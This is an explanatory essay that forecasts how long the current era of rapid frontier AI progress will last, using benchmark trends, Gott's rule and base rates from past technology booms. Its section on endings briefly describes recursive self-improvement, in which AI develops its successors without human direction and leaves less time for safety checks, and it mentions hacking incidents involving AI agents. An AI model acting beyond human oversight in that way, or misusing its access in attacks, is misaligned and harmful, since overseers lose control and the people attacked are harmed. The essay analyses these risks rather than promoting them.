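# How long the current era of frontier AI will last, and what that implies for estimates of catastrophe

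## What counts as the current era and how it could end

Frontier AI systems are the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time, such as the newest of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. The current era of frontier AI is the unbroken period in which these systems have improved much faster than AI did before. It has lasted between four and fourteen years so far, depending on where one starts to count. Investors and governments base plans on guesses about how long it will last, as do people who worry that far more capable systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future.

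Two questions about the era are easy to confuse. The first is how many more years frontier systems will keep improving at roughly the present rate, which can be forecast from evidence such as chip production or the record of earlier technology booms. The second is what builders, the people who develop frontier systems, should believe about the chance of catastrophe. If a builder puts that chance at 10%, a forecast of a longer era might change her estimate, since it leaves more years in which something can go wrong (and more years to make the systems safe). A stranger suggestion is that simply being alive and at work during the era should change her estimate, because her place in history is a clue to how many people will come after her. She can accept the forecast and reject that suggestion, so each needs its own argument.

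### Where the count starts

Four events have a fair claim to be the beginning.

| Start event | Date | Age at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | September 2012 | 14.2 years |
| Google researchers publish the transformer | June 2017 | 9.5 years |
| OpenAI's large scaling runs, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | February 2019 to May 2020 | 7.8 to 6.5 years |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4.0 years |

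Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition program, on two graphics chips. It won a competition by a wide margin, which turned computer vision towards neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. People who date the current era from AlexNet include image classifiers, the Go program AlphaGo and today's chatbots in it, because researchers made all of them by training neural networks with growing amounts of data and computing power.

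Starting the era in 2017 defines it by a single design, the transformer, and excludes AlexNet. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network that processes the words of a text in parallel and learns which of them bear on one another. Starting with the scaling runs defines the era more by strategy than by design, as the period in which companies spend more on computing to get more capable models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, with much the same architecture, and GPT-3 could do many tasks for which nobody had specifically trained it. Starting in November 2022, with ChatGPT, defines the era as a commercial boom. ChatGPT changed little technically, since OpenAI already sold access to similar models, but it attracted a mass public and, soon afterwards, investment on a new scale.

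The current era has no agreed start date. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates dramatic improvement from "at least GPT-1 in 2017" (OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018; the transformer was introduced in 2017) and adds that most people, somewhat arbitrarily, date the scaling era from 2019. Forecasters need to state which start date they use, because a rule that predicts how much longer the era will last from its age gives a forecast more than three times as long for a 2012 start as for a 2022 start.

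### How fast is rapid

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch refits the index as new models come in, so old scores can shift by a few points.

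GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This seems more like a change of pace within one era than the start of a new one, because progress was already fast and the same companies kept using the same kind of network.

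The other common yardstick is the time horizon, used by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. A model should complete tasks at its 50% time horizon half the time; the 80% horizon is stricter and so shorter. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth has since sped up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

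These figures are less certain than they look. METR can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or fewer could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or to 20. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure as they grew. One of the new tasks was to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

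Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the whole approach. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the horizon at 80% success on the company's real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. This is a serious objection to treating the horizon as a measure of usefulness at work, but a weaker one to the claim that frontier systems are improving fast, which Naam does not deny.

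### A test for the end

People have announced the end of rapid progress many times based on impressions, so it helps to set a test in advance. A workable test is whether the frontier improves at less than half its earlier rate over two full years. If it does, the era has ended. The earlier rate on Epoch's index is 14 points a year, so the threshold is 7. Claude Fable 5's score was 162 in June 2026, so a best score below about 176 in June 2028 would mean the era had ended. If the present trend continues, the best score will be about 190.

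The window has to be long because the frontier moves in jumps. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score in Epoch AI's table rose by only 0.3 points. Anyone using a one-year test would have concluded that the era had ended, just a few weeks before the pace nearly doubled. Over the two years to March 2025, the best score rose by 18 points, so a two-year test would have shown nothing unusual.

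The reference rate should also stay fixed. Suppose AI-assisted research doubled the pace for a while, and it then fell back to 14 points a year. A forecaster who measured against the peak would see a drop of half and come close to declaring the era over, even though progress would be as fast as it is today.

Scores can also level off because a test has run out of hard questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. Lee notes that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that they can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A slowdown should therefore appear in more than one measure before anyone treats it as the end of the era. Epoch AI looks for changes of pace in four measures, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests.

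If the earlier rate for METR's time horizon is the recent one of a doubling every four months, less than half that rate means a doubling time above eight months. A test based on rates has an advantage here over one based on levels, because errors in METR's estimates of how long people take on each task tend to affect the rate less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, while a systematic error in them could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger programmers, a possible bias that the check did not cover.

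METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch's begins in December 2021 and is very uncertain before 2023. Neither goes back to AlexNet in 2012, so the case for one unbroken era since then depends on methods having stayed continuous. A forecaster who wants an era whose progress has been measured throughout is better off starting it in 2019 or later.

### The four endings

An ending is any event that closes the era. There are four kinds, and only one of them is a disaster.

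The first possible ending is a plateau. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the lower half of an S-shaped curve, like the number of cases in an epidemic, which levels off when few people remain to infect. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of airspeed records. Engineers went through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved and then reached its limits, until ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h and nobody would pay for a successor. AI could also plateau because of physical limits or lack of money. The timing is hard to predict. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a flattening, but the next model released departed from their curve.

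Progress could also stop because governments forbid further development or companies agree to hold back. After a series of hacking incidents that involved AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A slowdown, unlike a halt, would end the era only if it cut the pace of progress by more than half for two years.

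Unlike the other possible endings, a handover of the research to AI would probably speed up progress. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a loop in which a company gives a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work and speeds up the development of its own successor. Each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. This would end the current era because human researchers would no longer set the pace, and forecasts based on their past progress would no longer be reliable.

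Some steps toward that handover have already happened. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026, in Russian) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But The Indian Express also reports METR's finding that human researchers remain in control of the process, so the handover has not happened at Anthropic.

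The remaining way the era could end is in catastrophe, which can result from a handover. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that full self-improvement within the next year or so would probably kill everyone. He also allows that it might go well, that the companies might stop or that progress might hit a bottleneck. Even someone who shares his fear needs separate probabilities for the era ending and for it ending in catastrophe. A 70% chance that the era ends within ten years does not imply a 70% chance of catastrophe, or any other particular figure.

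The half-rate test can detect a plateau or a halt, but it would miss a handover. Detecting a handover requires a separate marker, such as a frontier model that a company's AI systems designed and trained without human direction.

### The pauses of 2026

Some frontier development stopped during 2026. In August, Axios reported OpenAI's announcement that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a further pause in the training of the company's most capable models, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The news that week could have looked like the start of a deliberate halt.

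Releases resumed within weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report of the shelved release. OpenAI said the new model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Even if all frontier progress had stopped for those seven weeks, the loss at 14 points a year would be about 2 points on Epoch's index, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points each way for a single top model's score. An interruption this short would not be detectable in the index and is far from an end to the era, though it does show that a company will sometimes stop for safety reasons.

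### Terms for the estimates

A prior is the probability someone assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. For example, a forecaster who hasn't yet looked at any figures on chips or electricity might have a prior of 50% that the current era lasts past 2032. The figures may then raise or lower that estimate.

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If three of ten earlier technology booms ended within fifteen years, the base rate is 30%. Deciding which cases are comparable is the problem of choosing a reference class. Comparing AI with railways and electricity will give a different base rate from comparing it with earlier waves of AI research, which ended in funding collapses known as AI winters. A reference class can also consist of observers. Someone building AI may compare herself with all humans who ever live or only with other AI researchers,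 and arguments based on her place in history depend heavily on that choice.

The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the era's hazard stays at 10% a year, the era has a 90% chance of lasting another year and a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of lasting another five. A hazard can also change over time. A restaurant that has been open for ten years is less likely to close next year than one that opened last month, because most weak restaurants close before then. Someone who knows only a restaurant's age can therefore still make a rough guess at how long it will last.

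## Estimating the time left from the era's age

In 1969, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and thought of the best-known method for estimating how long something will last from its age. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and three times its age, or 24 years, would remain. At the end, three quarters would be over and a third of its age, or 2⅔ years, would remain. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and he published the method in *Nature* in 1993. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Caves (2000), retells the story from an interview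 Gott gave to *The New Yorker*, then argues that the method is unsound.

### Gott's rule

Call the era's age A and its total length, which nobody knows yet, T. If the present is a random moment in the era, the fraction that is already over, A/T, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The era will last more than t years longer if T is greater than A + t, which is the same as A/T being less than A/(A + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of A/(A + t) of falling below A/(A + t). So:

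P(the era lasts more than t longer) = A/(A + t)

This equals one half when t = A, so the median time left is A. Something of unknown lifespan therefore has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, which is known as Lindy's law. For a 95% interval, Gott leaves out the first and last fortieth of the lifespan, so the time left is between A/39 and 39A.

Under Gott's rule, the longer an era has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the next year. The chance is 1 in 8 for a seven-year-old era and 1 in 15 for a fourteen-year-old era.

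### Alexander's seven years

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Lindy's law to AI. Counting from 2019, he expected the scaling era to continue for "on average, another seven years", with a 22% chance that it would end in less than two. He was answering people who say that AI progress must level off before it becomes dangerous. He argued that they should either explain what will stop progress or treat AI as a black box and default to Lindy's law.

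Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, and Gott's rule puts the chance at about one in a billion. If it reads ten minutes, an eruption within the hour seems likely, and the rule puts the chance at about 86%.

The 22% is correct, since 1 − 7/9 = 0.22, but "on average" can only refer to the median. The mean of this distribution is infinite because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly. If every duration above 1,000 years counts as 1,000, a seven-year-old era has a mean of 35 years left. With a cap of a million years, the mean is 83, and it keeps growing as the cap rises. According to the blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012), lifetimes that follow a power law (a Pareto distribution) have a finite mean only if the exponent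 is greater than 1. In Gott's rule, the exponent is exactly 1.

The mean time left is seven years only if the exponent is 2. The median is then 2.9 years, and the chance that the era ends within two years is 40%, nearly double Alexander's figure. So it matters whether a forecaster uses the mean or the median, and it is a mistake to multiply a yearly benefit or risk by the "expected" number of years left under Gott's rule.

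Alexander also used the law to predict when researchers will find the next fundamental design for AI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he counts nine years since the transformer, which gives a median wait of nine more years for an advance of similar importance and a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. These forecasts don't estimate when the current era will end, because a new design would not necessarily end it; frontier systems could keep improving just as fast.

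### What the start date does to the forecast

The table applies Gott's rule, as of December 2026, to the possible start dates. If the era began with the scaling runs of 2019 and 2020, the table uses seven years as a middle value for its age.

| Start of the era | Age | Median end | Chance that it ends within three years | Chance that it lasts ten more years | 95% interval for the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
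| AlexNet, 2012 | 14.2 years | 2041 | 17% | 59% | 4 months to 554 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9.5 years | 2036 | 24% | 49% | 3 months to 371 years |
| Scaling runs, 2019–20 | 7 years | 2033 | 30% | 41% | 2 months to 273 years |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4.0 years | 2030 | 43% | 29% | 5 weeks to 156 years |

Starting the era with ChatGPT instead of AlexNet makes the estimated probability that it ends by late 2029 two and a half times as high, even though the evidence about AI is the same and only the definition of the era differs. The columns for three and ten years are the useful ones, because the 95% intervals are too wide to help anyone plan.

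The percentages cover all four kinds of ending together, and Gott's rule has no way to divide them up.

### Counting something other than years

Gott's rule doesn't require the age to be in years. One could instead count the people who have worked on AI so far, or the computing power companies have used on it, and treat the present as a random point in the era's eventual total. If that quantity grows exponentially, the estimate of the time left will be very different from one based on years.

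Suppose the running total doubles every d years. Gott's rule gives an even chance that the era ends before the total doubles again, so the median time left is d years. After t more years the total will be 2^(t/d) times what it is now, so the chance that the era lasts longer than that is 1/2^(t/d). The hazard is therefore constant, and the era's age, which was the whole basis of the calendar forecast, does not affect the result.

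| Clock | Growth | Median time left | Chance that the era ends within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Age of seven years | 7 years | 30% |
| Researchers | Doubles every five years | 5 years | 34% |
| Computing power | Fivefold a year | 5 months | 99% |

Gott's forecasts for the human species also depend on whether he counts years or births. Taking the species to be 200,000 years old, he set an upper limit of 7.8 million more years. Counting births, as the doomsday argument does, gives a much shorter time. According to Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, about 70 billion people have been born so far, so the upper limit is 2.7 trillion more births, which would take only 19,000 years at the current birth rate.

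In the 2015 paper *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, Alexey Turchin measured the age of AI research first in years and then by the amount of research done. He dated the field from 1950, which made it 65 years old and gave a 50% chance of human-level or "strong" AI by 2080. The number of AI publications had at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, and Turchin assumed that the neural-network boom had restored that pace. Measuring by research gave a 50% chance of strong AI by 2020 and a 95% chance by about 2035.

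His second estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. According to the figures he cites, publications grew by only about 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010, doubling every eight and a half years. At that rate, the 50% date moves to late 2023 and the 95% date to about 2052. Strong AI did not arrive by 2020, but the estimate gave that only even odds, so the miss is weak evidence about the method.

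A commenter on Turchin's post made the more basic objection that the calculation only estimates when the exponential growth of human AI research will stop. That growth could stop because researchers build strong AI, but also because they lose interest or run out of resources. Turchin agreed and added human extinction as another possible reason. His 2035 date is therefore better read as a forecast of when an era ends than of when strong AI arrives.

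The right clock depends on what would end the era. If it ends because researchers have used up the good ideas, the number of people who have looked for them matters more than the number of years. A political halt seems to depend more on elections and public opinion, which follow the calendar. The case for measuring age in computing power is weak, because a forecaster has no reason to treat her place in the era as a random hour of chip time. It would also have produced a poor forecast. If computing power grew fivefold a year throughout, someone who used this clock when ChatGPT came out would have given the era a 1 in 625 chance of lasting until November 2026. The researcher clock would have given 57%, and the calendar clock 49% with a start in February 2019. One era's survival is too little evidence to choose between 57% and 49%, but it is strong evidence against the clock that gave 1 in 625.

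### The assumption about lifespans

In December 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves chose the six dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), a later version of his critique, reports that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their age.

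Gott replied that his rule applied only to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. Caves agrees, and thinks Gott thereby concedes the argument. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, so a dog of unknown age has an even chance of being in that half. That no longer holds once we know the dog is twelve. The random-moment argument is valid for something whose age is unknown, but forecasting how much time it has left requires knowing its age.

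With a known age, the correct method is to start from a prior for the total lifespan, rule out every lifespan shorter than the age and scale up the rest. If S(x) is the prior probability of lasting at least x years, then:

P(the era lasts more than t longer) = S(A + t)/S(A)

This equals A/(A + t) only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means that a lifespan T has a prior density proportional to 1/T². Such a prior has no time scale, so a thing has an even chance of doubling its current age whether it has lasted an hour or a thousand years. Gott's rule therefore depends on an assumption about lifespans that its usual derivation leaves out.

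Gott later endorsed a derivation with an explicit prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total duration. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) sets out a version of it for the total number of humans. Caves objects that the derivation ignores that long-lived things are more likely to be in progress when someone looks. Correcting for this multiplies the prior by T, so only a 1/T² prior leads to Gott's rule.

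### A derivation without a random moment

A better argument for the same formula assumes that the era's hazard is constant but unknown. Each year the era survives is then evidence that the hazard is low, so the forecast of the time left lengthens even though the hazard itself has not changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this can happen even when the hazard rises over time, as long as its size is uncertain.

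Caves's example of an excited atom illustrates this. If the atom's mean lifetime is known to be 20 minutes, then after 15 minutes it has a 5% chance of lasting another hour, the same as a newly excited atom. Gott's rule gives 20%. But someone who didn't know the mean lifetime would learn something about it from the 15 minutes, so she could reasonably let her forecast depend on the atom's age.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, consider events that occur at an unknown constant rate. If none has occurred in T years, they put the chance of none in the next t years at T/(T + t). This is Gott's rule with the observation period as the age. In effect, they treat all rates as equally likely before the observations, then give less weight to high rates because the event has not happened.

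This answers the objection that Gott's rule has no valid derivation, but the result still depends on the choice of prior. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their prior gives little probability to very low rates, so the rule does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. They also show that a little more data can change the estimate. In 2022, seven years after Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, the rule gave a 52% chance of another before 2030. Using the dates of the last three such earthquakes raised it to 62%.

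Benétreau-Dupin objects that a person who knows nothing about how long something will last should not be able to predict it. He proposes representing that ignorance with a family of priors instead of a single one. For a seven-year-old era, the chance of ending within three years is 30% with a 1/T² prior, but 16% with 1/T^1.5 and 51% with 1/T³. The 30% is best treated as a rough middle value, because ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer the exponent 2.

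### What knowledge of the process changes

Nobody would use Gott's rule to predict how long a woman will live on her fiftieth birthday, because we already know roughly how long people live. The rule would give her a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. Caves thinks that most human institutions also have typical time scales, such as the length of a career or a generation, and that current information about an institution is usually more useful than its age. For example, a theatre's accounts are a better guide to a show's prospects than the show's opening date.

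To include a time scale without discarding age, Caves suggests the hazard (1/T)(T/τ)^β, where T is the current age, τ is the time scale and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0 this is Gott's rule, and with β = 1 the hazard is constant at 1/τ. Caves tried it on the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, with a time scale of 60 years. The journal's chance of lasting another 123 years was 50% under Gott's rule, 31% with β = ½ and 13% with the constant hazard.

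For a seven-year-old AI era and a time scale τ of ten years, chosen only for illustration, the same formula gives a 28% chance that the era ends within three years with β = ½ and 26% with a constant hazard. Gott's rule gives 30%. The chance that the era lasts more than 30 further years varies more, from 19% under Gott's rule to 11% with β = ½ and 5% with a constant hazard. If the time scale is close to the era's age, Gott's rule is therefore adequate for the next few years but overstates the chance that the era lasts for decades more. A short time scale would change the near-term estimate too, since with τ at three years and a constant hazard, the chance of an ending within three years is 63%.

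### Why the rule seems to succeed

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway productions that were running on 27 May 1993, and considered the results a success. His predictions did well partly because the intervals were enormous. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so Gott predicted it would run for another 100 days to 415 years. Caves points out that anyone could have given an interval that wide and been right.

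Olum looked up the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. The distribution peaked at 50 to 100 days, and beyond the peak the density of running times fell roughly as 1/T^1.7, apart from a few very long runs. This is close to the 1/T² that Gott's rule requires. The rule therefore worked tolerably for established shows because of this pattern in Broadway running times, which Gott had not used in his argument. It failed for very young shows. In one of Olum's examples, the rule gave a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, while the records implied 78%. Few shows in Gott's sample were that young, so this error hardly affected his results.

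A forecaster needs the lifespans of comparable eras to know whether Gott's rule suits the AI era. There is no particular reason to expect eras of technological progress to end in the same pattern as established Broadway shows. If they did, a seven-year-old era would have a 22% chance of ending within three years and a median of about twelve years left.

### Trends that people notice late

Turchin admitted that he was not really observing AI research at a random moment. The same is true of anyone who asks about the current era in 2026. In 2013, hardly anyone outside the field wondered how long the progress that began with AlexNet would last. People ask now because the trend has become large, which takes time.

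A simple correction is to leave out the years in which nobody would have asked how long the era would last. If these are the first b years, the present is at best a random moment in the rest of the era, and the chance that the era lasts more than t more years becomes (A − b)/(A − b + t). Someone who dates the era from the scaling runs but would never have thought about it before ChatGPT should use an age of four years, which raises the chance that it ends within three years from 30% to 43%. If attention keeps growing with the trend, most of the people who ask will do so late in the era, and the time left is probably shorter still. This is the best argument for counting people instead of years.

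The derivation from an unknown hazard avoids part of this problem because it doesn't assume that we are observing the era at a random moment. It still needs the correction for the early years. If progress had fizzled out in 2020, nobody would now be forecasting the end of an era that began in 2019, so surviving those first years is only weak evidence of a low hazard.

### When to use the rule

Even Caves calls Gott's rule the best bet when no time scale can be identified. The rule is reasonable for a first estimate, before looking at other evidence, as long as the thing's age didn't prompt the question. It is a mistake to use it for something with a typical lifespan, like a dog, or for a process whose workings are well understood.

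Forecasters understand only part of what drives AI progress. Alexander observes that they know how data centres work and what they cost, are unsure how long researchers can keep finding new sources of training data, and don't know why scaling laws (the regular gains from larger models and more computing) hold. Gott's rule is most useful for the part that nobody understands. A forecaster who dates the era from 2017 or 2019 could start with a 24% to 30% chance that it ends within three years, then revise that estimate as she learns about chips, money and the fate of earlier booms.

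She should also update the estimate as the era ages. If an era that is seven years old now is still going in December 2029, it will be ten years old, and the chance that it ends in the following three years will be 23%. But if she has meanwhile adopted a forecast based on data about chips and electricity, she should not lengthen that forecast further merely because the era has survived. The additional chips and power stations are part of why it survived, so she would be counting the same evidence twice.

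## What earlier technology booms suggest

Whether Gott's rule suits the AI era depends on how long earlier technology booms lasted. Nobody keeps a list of them, so forecasters have to work out the base rate themselves.

### Building the base rate

A forecaster should choose the reference class and list its members before looking up how long they lasted, because anyone who knows the durations can find a reason to leave out an awkward case. She should then measure every duration by the same criterion. She should keep cases that are still running, or whose data stop before the end, and record them as "at least this long", because dropping them would remove the longest-lived cases. Finally, she should take the cases that lasted at least as long as the current era has so far and calculate the share that ended within a few years of reaching that age.

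The reference class is ten episodes in which a technology's performance or funding rose fast for several years and attracted wide notice. Each episode runs from the first year of fast growth to the last advance before a gap of at least five years. Five are spending booms and five are trends in performance or cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) contains yearly prices for dozens of technologies and is the source for four of the trends. The dates of the AI, railway and telecom booms are conventional, and historians could move most of them by a year or two.

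| Case | Measure | Period or data | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI boom | Research funding | 1956–1974 | 18 years |
| Expert systems (second AI boom) | Funding and sales | 1980–1987 | 7 years |
| British railway mania | Investment | 1844–1847 | 3 years |
| US telecom boom | Investment | 1996–2000 | 4 years |
| Crewed lunar flight | Flights to the Moon | 1968–1972 | 4 years |
| Airspeed | Official record | 1906–1965 | 59 years |
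| Moore's law | Price of a transistor | 38 yearly prices | At least 37 years |
| Solar power | Price of a module | 34 yearly prices | At least 33 years |
| Hard disks | Price of storage | 20 yearly prices | At least 19 years |
| Genome sequencing | Cost of sequencing DNA | 13 yearly prices | At least 12 years |

Some entries required judgment. Nobody set official airspeed records during the world wars, but aircraft kept getting faster, so those gaps don't count as endings. The airspeed trend does end with the 1965 record, which stood for eleven years and was then beaten by only 6%. Solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, but ending the case there would still make it about twenty years long. Memory chips are excluded because their prices depend on the same advances as transistor prices, so including both would count one trend twice. Hard disks are included because, as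 Farmer and Lafond point out, their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density.

The next table gives the share of cases that ended within three years of reaching the AI era's present age. The percentages use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary ending and one imaginary survival to each count, because a count of 0 out of 5 doesn't mean the risk is zero.

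| Age of the AI era | Spending booms | Performance trends | All cases | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (from ChatGPT) | 3 of 4: 67% | 0 of 5: 14% | 3 of 9: 36% | 43% |
| 7 years (from the scaling runs) | 1 of 2: 50% | 0 of 5: 14% | 1 of 7: 22% | 30% |
| 14.2 years (from AlexNet) | 0 of 1: 33% | 0 of 4: 17% | 0 of 5: 14% | 17% |

The full list gives slightly lower figures than Gott's rule, but ten cases are too few for the difference to mean much. The choice of comparison class matters far more. For a seven-year-old era, the chance that it ends within three years is 14% if AI is like transistors and 50% if it is like the spending booms, though the 50% rests on just two cases. The estimates also depend on how individual cases are dated. If lunar flight began in May 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing, it lasted eleven years and joins the cases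 that lasted more than seven.

Both classes are biased. A price trend that stopped after two or three years would probably never have entered a database, and Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved. So the true risk for performance trends is probably above 14%. Spending booms are biased the other way, because people remember the ones that crashed, such as the railway mania, more readily than decades of steady investment in things like electricity grids.

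The AI era is defined by performance, which supports the lower figure, but its progress has depended on rapidly rising spending. A forecaster who gives the two classes equal weight gets 32%. Progress may continue even if spending crashes, just as internet traffic kept growing after telecom investment collapsed in 2000.

### The two AI winters

The closest precedents are the two earlier AI booms. The first began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Governments, above all the US military's research agency, paid for programs that proved theorems, played draughts and followed simple instructions in English. The methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, which had too many possibilities to search. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what it promised. By 1974 the British and American governments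 had cut their support sharply.

The second boom was in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one from 1980 to configure computer orders, and Japan began a large state project in 1982. The rules were expensive to maintain. In 1987 the market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up, and a second winter followed.

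Both booms ended when sponsors lost patience, even though the underlying hardware kept improving. NASA also cut the lunar programme short, cancelling its last planned landings to save money rather than because of technical failure. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) opens its imagined future of AI with the final departure from the Moon, on 14 December 1972, when further progress in space had seemed certain. These cases suggest watching the funders of frontier systems as closely as the benchmarks.

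### How well trends extrapolate

A base rate shows how often trends end, but not how wrong a forecaster would have been to assume that each trend would continue. Farmer and Lafond measured those errors by hindcasting, which means using only the data available at a past date to forecast later prices that are now known. They used 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. For each starting year, they took the average rate of price change over the previous five years, extended it for up to twenty years and compared the result with actual prices. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

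Their model treats the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used and τ the number of years ahead, then:

expected squared error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. With five past changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about three times the error five years ahead. The real errors grew with the forecast horizon in roughly this way but were larger, because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well. They concluded that breaks in trend happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slower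 than forecast, although fewer technologies had enough data to test this.

Under the same model, a forecaster could easily mistake noise for the end of an era. Transistor prices fell by an average of 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, with yearly shocks of 0.24. Even if the underlying trend had not changed, someone with seven years of such data would see progress over the next two years run at less than half its earlier rate about 10% of the time. Including the carry-over between years raises this to about 14%. Frontier AI may be more or less noisy than transistors, but the half-rate test could also give a false alarm there if it relied on a single measure.

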